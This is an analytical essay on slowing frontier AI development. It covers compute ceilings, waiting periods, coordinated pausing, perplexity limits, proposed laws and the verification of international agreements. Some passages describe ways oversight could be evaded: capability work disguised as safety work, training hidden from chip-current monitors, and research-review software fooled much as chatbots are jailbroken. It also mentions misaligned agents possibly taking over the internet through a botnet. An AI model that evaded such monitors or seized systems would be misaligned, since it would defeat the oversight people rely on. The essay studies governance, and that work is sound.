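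A ceiling on computation needs much less judgement. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to do $10^{15}$ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. In 90 days they can do at most

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. An inspector who can count the chips and measure their electricity use can work this out without knowing anything about the model.

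A fixed ceiling on the computing used in a training run restricts companies less as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result each year, after two years the ceiling allows a model that would once have needed four times as much. The regulator could cut the ceiling to a quarter in that time, but the rule would then cover more companies and eventually some universities. A ceiling on single training runs also doesn't stop a company from using more computing for reinforcement learning or to let the finished model reason for longer. A ceiling on all the computing used for AI research, which Lifland prefers to checkpoints, closes some of these gaps. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary service to customers, since both can run on the same chips.

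A waiting period slows development by less than its length, because the company can keep using its older model in the meantime. If research goes $s$ times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of $w$ days delays the next model by about

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days, provided the old model couldn't finish the work during the wait. With $w = 75$ and $s = 1.25$, the delay is 15 days. With $s = 4$, it is 56 days. So the rule does little when new models help only slightly, and it slows development more as self-improvement gets faster. This is a useful property in a rule meant to prevent runaway acceleration.

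The rule also needs a careful definition of a new model. If it applies only to improvements of at least 25%, a company could make five improvements of 10%, which together make its model about 61% better ($1.1^5 \approx 1.61$), without ever having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

### The letter of 2023 and coordinated pausing

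In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public, verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers couldn't arrange a pause quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk, one of the signatories, launched xAI within four months.

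Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

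This is a fair point about experiments on models, but safety research isn't the only use for extra time. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to hire inspectors, write reporting rules and work out how to monitor chips, none of which requires a capable model. But the delay would have had to last until these measures took effect, and the letter didn't guarantee that.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the letter, suggested that companies could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate each year, backed by a new organisation. It did not specify the rate or how to measure it.

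Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses specified research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
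5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety conditions.

The third step is the most important. Under an ordinary company policy, only the developer that discovers a danger stops, so testing can put it at a disadvantage. Under coordinated pausing, its rivals stop too, so they share the loss and honest testing does the developer less harm. This also gives a company some power to stop competitors by reporting a danger, so someone independent should confirm the finding before the others have to pause.

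Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to bring this about: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and law. An agreement among developers could break competition law, which forbids competitors from restricting output together. If two companies agree to release their next models six months late, customers must wait six months longer for a better product, as they would under a cartel. The companies would also have to exchange information about their unreleased models, which could help them coordinate prices or products.

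Companies that agree to pause AI development may break antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was harmful. A shared auditor reduces direct contact between companies, but an agreement to pause whenever the auditor calls for it could still be illegal. A law that requires the pause largely removes this risk.

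### Amodei's two essays

Interest in common limits returned in 2026, this time from inside the companies. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers slow down or stop together if AI began improving itself too fast for society to manage. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter on pacing the frontier, which means limiting how fast capability advances so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

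Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He said he changed his mind because of AI's growing contribution to building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that those governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

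He accepts that companies need the government's help with the middle step. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he wants limited exemptions from competition law so that companies can cooperate on safety. Narrow exemptions would be wise, since companies can be allowed to agree on a test for dangerous capabilities without being allowed to agree on prices or release dates.

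Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives the proposed terms. Evaluators would get desks, entry badges, company computers and direct access to staff, with permissions similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

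Embedded evaluators could make a waiting period much easier to check. Suppose that one in every 200 research jobs a new model does during its waiting period is capability work disguised as safety work. An evaluator who inspects 500 jobs at random has a $1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\%$ chance of including at least one disguised job. But if she recognises only one in five of them, her chance of catching the company falls to about 39%. Her expertise and the completeness of the records therefore matter as much as her access.

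An evaluator's access may also be narrower than the term "employee-like access" suggests. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment, which OpenAI has matched, but says neither company has given evaluators full access of this kind. He attributes this partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who discovers a violation can publish it but can't order anyone to stop.

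On 30 November Amodei proposed laws that would give the government that power. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and have five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
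3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help make later models more capable. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. The government could stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

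The last part is a system of checkpoints. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei prefers it to a ceiling on computing but proposes no specific thresholds. Most of the law's effect would depend on them, because it would change little if regulators set them above anything companies expect to build in the next few years, while low thresholds could amount to a pause.

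The power to block a model goes well beyond testing it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while risk assessment is so undeveloped, but he would still rather the government made those judgements than companies. That seems right, because a company that misjudges its own model keeps the profit, while the damage also falls on everyone else.

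Lifland also estimates how much the waiting period would slow development. His group's model assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying delays the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the model could easily be wrong about how fast automated research would go. The estimates still suggest that a 90-day wait is useful but far from sufficient if safety work needs years. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, similarly objects in the Common Dreams report that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

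Amodei still opposes a full pause, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on what other countries do, so Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he wouldn't, his opposition rests on the other two reasons, and he needs a better argument that companies can build these systems safely.

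AI's benefits are also a weaker argument against a short pause than against a permanent one. Bostrom's calculations showed that a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk enough, even for someone who cares a great deal about the lives AI might save. Amodei's critics can find some support in his own estimate that a year or two of extra alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he's right, waiting longer than 90 days could be worth a good deal.

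### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

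A waiting period limits speed but eventually allows any level of capability. Altman and Brockman's limit would stop development at one level of capability until developers showed that they had adequate safeguards for the next. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on how well models can be monitored, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This could restrain OpenAI itself, since GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

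Unlike a waiting period, a limit would also let less advanced companies catch up with the leader. Karpf thought Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in September, so each company's most distinctive proposal suits its position. That doesn't make either proposal insincere. Amodei's checkpoints could also hold back a leader, and OpenAI gave competitors valuable information when it published figures on its own progress. But because the proposals suit the companies making them, there is reason to judge them by their effects, whatever the companies' motives.

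### Perplexity

OpenAI would set its limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a sample, take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For $n$ tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens in a row, its log-perplexity is $(0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079)/3 = 1.386$ and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 has a log-perplexity of 0.924 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Predicting every token with certainty would give a perplexity of 1, but no model can do that with ordinary text because a sentence can continue in many sensible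 ways.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's measurements for its models since GPT-3.5. They show how well each model predicts OpenAI's own internal code. The perplexities here assume natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
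| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Expected new abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He worries that AI will soon find better ways to pretrain models, as it has found new results in mathematics, and that as early as 2027 this could cause an "avalanche" of advances too fast for safety research to match. A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would apply whether people or AI systems had made the advance.

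A perplexity limit would also account for more efficient methods, which a ceiling on computation misses. If a company finds a way to get the same predictions with half the computing, it could train a model that predicts better without exceeding the ceiling, but the perplexity limit would prevent this.

Comparing different laboratories' models is difficult, however, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, so that the sum of $-\ln p_i$ over the whole text is 200 for each. If one model divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are $200/250 = 0.80$ and $200/200 = 1.00$, and a regulator could mistake the first for a much better model. Dividing both totals by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for each and solves this particular problem.

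A figure for code still can't be compared with a figure for novels, because code is more predictable than most prose. Even on the same text, a model does better if its training included similar material, which may give OpenAI's models an advantage on OpenAI's code. If a company trains on the test itself, its model's score improves without the model becoming generally more capable.

Laboratories can partly overcome this by running their models on the same data. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the dataset OpenAI used, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would do better to keep a secret collection of new texts, test every company's model on it, and replace the texts regularly.

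A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures pretraining and leaves out much of what developers do afterwards. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because of reasoning and other later training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made before 2026. A company close to such a limit could keep improving its models by spending more on reinforcement learning.

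Pachocki acknowledges this and proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements. A workable rule could apply when a model crosses a limit on either perplexity or test performance, so that a company couldn't avoid it by improving only one measure. The plan is at an early stage. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

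### A ban, or no slowdown yet

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

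These penalties would satisfy the third test better than any fine. Even a small chance of prison may deter an executive who would risk the shareholders' money, and engineers might refuse to do illegal work. The bill would also bind every American developer, willing or not.

The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that today's frontier models already match people on a broad range of tasks, and a company could reply that they still fail at many others. The broad reading would ban useful products that people already rely on, while under the narrow one companies may get very close to superintelligence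 before the ban applies. The pause is better designed in this respect, because it would restrict advanced development while the agency worked out more precise rules.

The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats did well in November's elections, but President Trump could veto such a bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump's promise to "only encourage superintelligence".

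The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues for preparing to slow down without doing so yet. This resembles Carlsmith's argument for building the brakes, and both work only if tests reveal the danger in time. Preparation would need to include the legal power to act, because passing a law after the warning could take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

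Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. In September he said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can slow down without a common rule. But companies are least likely to delay voluntarily when a close rival is about to release something, which is when a rule would help most. We also can't predict from such delays what the least careful company will do.

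Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei proposes but worries that the assessments and audits will be too weak. Major companies already test their models before release and bring in outside testers, so merely requiring tests might change little. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. An audit that checks only whether a company has followed its own procedures could approve a dangerous model.

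Three changes would strengthen audits. The regulator could choose and pay the auditor, so that a company couldn't replace a strict one with a lenient one. The auditor could run new tests instead of just reading the company's results. And the law could prohibit the release of a model until it passed, so that unclear results would delay the release instead of permitting it. This last change would delay more safe models, and the regulator would need enough staff to keep those delays from lasting months.

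### What is law and what is only proposed

At the beginning of December 2026, no American law required a company to slow development or let regulators stop a dangerous training run.

| Status | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California's SB 53 | Requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| In force | European Union's AI Act | Requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks |
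| Passed, in effect from 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Imposes safety and reporting duties on frontier developers |
| Voluntary | Federal order of June 2026 | Creates a process for sharing models with the government before release |
| Voluntary | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Voluntary | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outsiders a closer view of safety practices |
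| Planned | Industry standards body | Would set common standards |
| Proposed | Amodei's five principles, OpenAI's limits, the Sanders-Casar bill | Would restrict the development of advanced AI in different ways |

The AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator block a model. The European Commission can restrict sales of a general-purpose model in the EU or order its withdrawal, but a company could still train the model elsewhere and use it there for research. SB 53 requires disclosure but doesn't block a model's release. Its fines go up to \$1 million per violation, which is small beside the \$400 million gain in the earlier example. A company could lose more than the fine by reporting an embarrassing incident, although concealing it would also risk lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

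Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September, so it includes companies that have shown little interest in slowing down. But nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit noted that month in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. The June order, described in ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is also voluntary. The planned standards body could write better tests than Congress would, but a company could ignore its standards unless a law or an important customer required them.

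A federal law could also weaken existing rules, because Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. Amodei opposes preemption for frontier safety in most cases. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than its chief executive's essays. In a post on X that Common Dreams reproduced, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that the company had supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. The waiting period in the November essay would require a company to hold back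 even a model that seems harmless. Amodei now promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will support a strong law, and suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and ask the company whether it supports it.

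## Agreements between states

A law that makes every American company wait doesn't bind Chinese companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. National rules therefore ease the tension between speed and caution within a country, but not between countries. The fear of being overtaken also makes it harder to pass strict rules at home.

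Carlsmith treats restraint between states as the hardest case because nobody can fine the United States or China or shut down their data centres, as a government can with a company. An agreement between them would need a limit that both sides can state in the same terms, a way to check compliance, a response to cheating, and a way to raise or lift the limit later.

### A limit both sides can state

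Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. In their draft agreement, the United States and China each have a veto and lead a coalition that other countries can join. The agreement limits computing operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

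| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | More than $10^{23}$ operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | More than $10^{22}$ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

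The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about \$500,000 in 2025. These limits are strict. The 90-day run on 100,000 chips from the previous section would use about 310 times as much computing as the ban allows. Training even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took three times the computing allowed. Companies could keep running the models they already have, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and set them low because nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model.

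### Finding the chips

Frontier training takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could therefore track nearly all new AI chips.

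*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how states could verify an agreement. Firms would record each time a component was transferred or stored, and inspectors and cameras in the factories would watch for unauthorised production. China is building its own supply chain, so its factories would need inspectors too. Taiwan could take part without signing the agreement. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

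The chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site. Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Their plan is unusually demanding, since it is the only one of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that would gather chips into monitored facilities.

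### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site need to know whether its chips are training a new model or only running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange much more data to train a large model than to run one. Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore let a company serve its customers but prevent it from training a large model.

Electricity use also reveals training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside an AI chip to measure the current going into it. He recorded the chip idling and running finished models, then fitted a program to recognise this permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes,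 typically within three seconds.

The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms that came from only a few chips at once, since large training runs use many chips together. A worse problem is that an operator who secretly trains a model during the initial recording can make training look normal. The monitor may then miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

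Inspectors could also record the data going in and out of a cluster and check it later against what the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for this that both countries could trust, though the design is only an outline so far. With good records, inspectors could rerun some of the declared work and see whether the results match.

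Chips might eventually keep these records themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a second processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. It would count the chip's operations, keep a digital fingerprint of the training data, and erase its secret keys if someone broke in. Because it would account for everything the chip did, it could also show that the chip had not done a certain kind of work. According to the paper, this design still needs research and development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for the most secure versions of this technology, so they want inspectors on site until it is ready.

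If neither side trusts any of these checks, each can turn off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because companies would also lose the income from running existing models.

### What inspectors would miss

A small hidden site could break the limit. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 130 H100s could do $10^{24}$ operations in 90 days. The chips would cost about \$4 million, and a site that small might be very hard to find. But the limit is far below the frontier, so breaking it wouldn't immediately produce a leading model. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about ten years to match the 100,000-chip run. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a site that started two years from now would need about 13 months to match it.

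Counting chips also can't reveal better methods, since people can devise them without a data centre. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that monitored training runs used only approved techniques. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that software could review the code so inspectors needn't see all of a company's secrets. It warns that developers could disguise forbidden work to fool the software, much as users jailbreak a chatbot. Inspectors might also find no trace of a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

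It's much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption looks weaker now that AI agents can do some alignment research. Inspectors may also need to know what people ask models to do, and companies and armed forces are much less likely to allow that than to let inspectors count their chips.

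### A limit that weakens every year

Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year. If that continues, a limit between states will weaken just as a national ceiling on computing would. To hold capability at the same level after $n$ years, the coalition would have to lower the original limit $L_0$ to

$$L_n = \frac{L_0}{3^n}.$$

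The size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink in the same way:

| Years from now | What $10^{24}$ operations could then achieve, in today's operations | Limit needed to hold capability level | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | 16 |
| 1 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 5.3 |
| 2 | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.8 |
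| 3 | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.6 |
| 5 | $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.07 |

After a little over five years, the unchanged limit would allow a model as good as one from the 100,000-chip run. The coalition could prevent this by cutting the limit by about 24% every three months, but after two and a half years it would have to monitor single H100s, and eventually home computers. Regular cuts can therefore keep the agreement working for a few years, but not for decades unless methods improve more slowly. If research restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the unmonitored cluster would take almost seven years to shrink to one H100.

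Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. To allow for such jumps, the head of the coalition's technical body could tighten the limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could restore the looser limit by withholding its approval. It would be safer to cut the limits automatically at regular intervals unless both countries agreed to stop, but that might make them less willing to sign.

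### Responding to cheats and lifting the limit

Under the draft, a country that suspects cheating can ask for an inspection, and the accused country has to open the site within 24 hours. But both the United States and China must approve every such inspection, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. In practice, each of the two would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence agencies to check the other.

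The penalties start with sanctions and go up to sabotage, seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. They also apply to countries that never joined. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it has to give up or permanently disable its large clusters. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less believable against a nuclear power, because an air strike could start a war that kills millions of people.

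Scher and colleagues would lift the limits once alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years, though they leave the exact conditions open. Carlsmith worries that inspecting any new system for approval could expose its secrets to rival states. A national regulator can inspect a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, but an international inspector may secretly work for a rival state, and anything that leaks could speed up a hidden project. The leading country could share its methods openly, but it would then lose much of its lead. He suggests AI tools might be able to evaluate a system without exposing how it works, but nobody knows yet whether this would be good enough.

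Even so, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending system for at least a few years. He doubts that a pause could last for decades, because methods would keep improving and governments would change. Scher and colleagues want the option of a much longer halt in case alignment turns out to be very hard. Whether such a halt could last depends mainly on whether countries can stop research in each other's territory.

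### An arms treaty that worked and one that failed

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. It required each side to cut its deployed strategic warheads to 6,000, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side disclosed where its weapons were, shared data from missile tests and let the other monitor it by satellite. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and both sides met the limits by 2001 despite having been enemies for decades.

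North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA later asked for a special inspection after other countries supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea then left the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea continued its programme. Detecting the problem did not stop the programme because the response was not strong enough to change the government's mind.

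An AI agreement would be harder to keep than START I. One side could have hidden 60 of its 6,000 warheads without much changing the balance, but a single hidden project that built a superintelligence could be disastrous for everyone. AI also earns money for private companies, unlike missiles. And a limit on computing would become outdated sooner than a limit on warheads. START I took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, a computing limit drafted at the start of such talks would be nearly 20,000 times too loose by the time it was signed.

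In some ways, an agreement on AI is easier to enforce. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and the draft's low limit should leave time to act after a small violation. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, many of them civilian, so regular inspection of data centres is at least possible.

### Spending a lead

A country can also try to get ahead and then use some of its lead for safety. Export controls help by denying a rival the best chips. Carlsmith describes a version that Amodei proposed in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies uses its advantage to bring other countries into a common system. This is the national version of burning a lead, so the extra time depends on how long the lead is:

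| | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time if the leader spends all of it | 6 months | 12 months |
| Extra time if it keeps two months in reserve | 4 months | 10 months |
| Extra time if the rival starts working twice as fast | 3 months | 6 months |
| Remaining risk after spending the whole lead, starting from 10% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

The last row assumes that safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year. A four-year joint pause would reduce the same risk to 3.2%. A leader that slows to half speed gains no more time than one that stops, because the rival would take 12 months to close a six-month gap, but the leader would use six of those months for its own development.

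Export controls could make the lead last longer. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If a rival has a share $s$ of the leader's computing, equally good methods at the start, and no way to get more chips, it will match a leader that has stopped after about

$$8 \log_2 \frac{1}{s} \text{ months}.$$

This gives eight months if the rival has half as much computing and 27 months if it has a tenth. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 17 to 47 months for the second figure. The time would be shorter if the rival smuggled in chips, built its own or stole the leader's model.

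This strategy is useful when a rival refuses to cooperate, but it gives the rival a strong reason to hurry. A national lead is also hard to use to slow down. American companies are so close to one another that any company that slowed down by the country's whole lead over China would fall behind the others, unless a common rule slowed them too.

### Deterring a dash by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could deter states from rushing towards superintelligence. A country that expects its rivals to wreck such a project has less reason to start one. This requires no treaty, and the rivals don't have to believe that AI could escape human control, as long as they fear what another country would do with it.

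Suppose rushing to build superintelligence costs a country 2 units, is worth 10 if it succeeds, and has a 50% chance of success if nobody interferes. The expected gain is $0.5 \times 10 - 2 = 3$. If a rival has a 60% chance of stopping the attempt by sabotage, the expected gain falls to $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 10 - 2 = 0$, and if the rival's chance is any higher, it is negative. But if the country protects its data centres well enough to cut that chance to 30%, the expected gain is 1.5 and the attempt is attractive again.

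This is why Carlsmith thinks such a standoff is dangerously unstable. It depends on countries being unable to defend themselves, and each has a strong reason to try. A government could also mistake an ordinary data centre for part of a dash and start a war. Still, Carlsmith thinks sabotage may have a role, partly because the threat arises naturally from existing rivalries. It could also support an agreement, for example if countries deliberately built approved data centres where others could easily destroy them if cooperation broke down.

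### When restraint could backfire

Carlsmith is most worried that international restraint could concentrate power. A national aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any. States have no comparable neutral body to approve AI systems, so whoever controls the approvals may end up controlling the most powerful AI as well. Monitoring research closely enough to rule out secret projects could also require frightening levels of surveillance.

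If democracies slow down and an authoritarian state doesn't, that state could also gain lasting military and economic dominance. Even in a pause that everyone observes, the leader could lose its advantage if it had to share its methods to get new systems approved. Badly designed rules could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. These dangers don't apply equally to every plan. For example, a company that unilaterally drops out of the race doesn't concentrate power, though it may hand the lead to someone worse.

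### Where the United States and China stand

Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump opposed new rules that could slow AI but said the authorities could step in when necessary. China put more emphasis on keeping advanced systems under human control.

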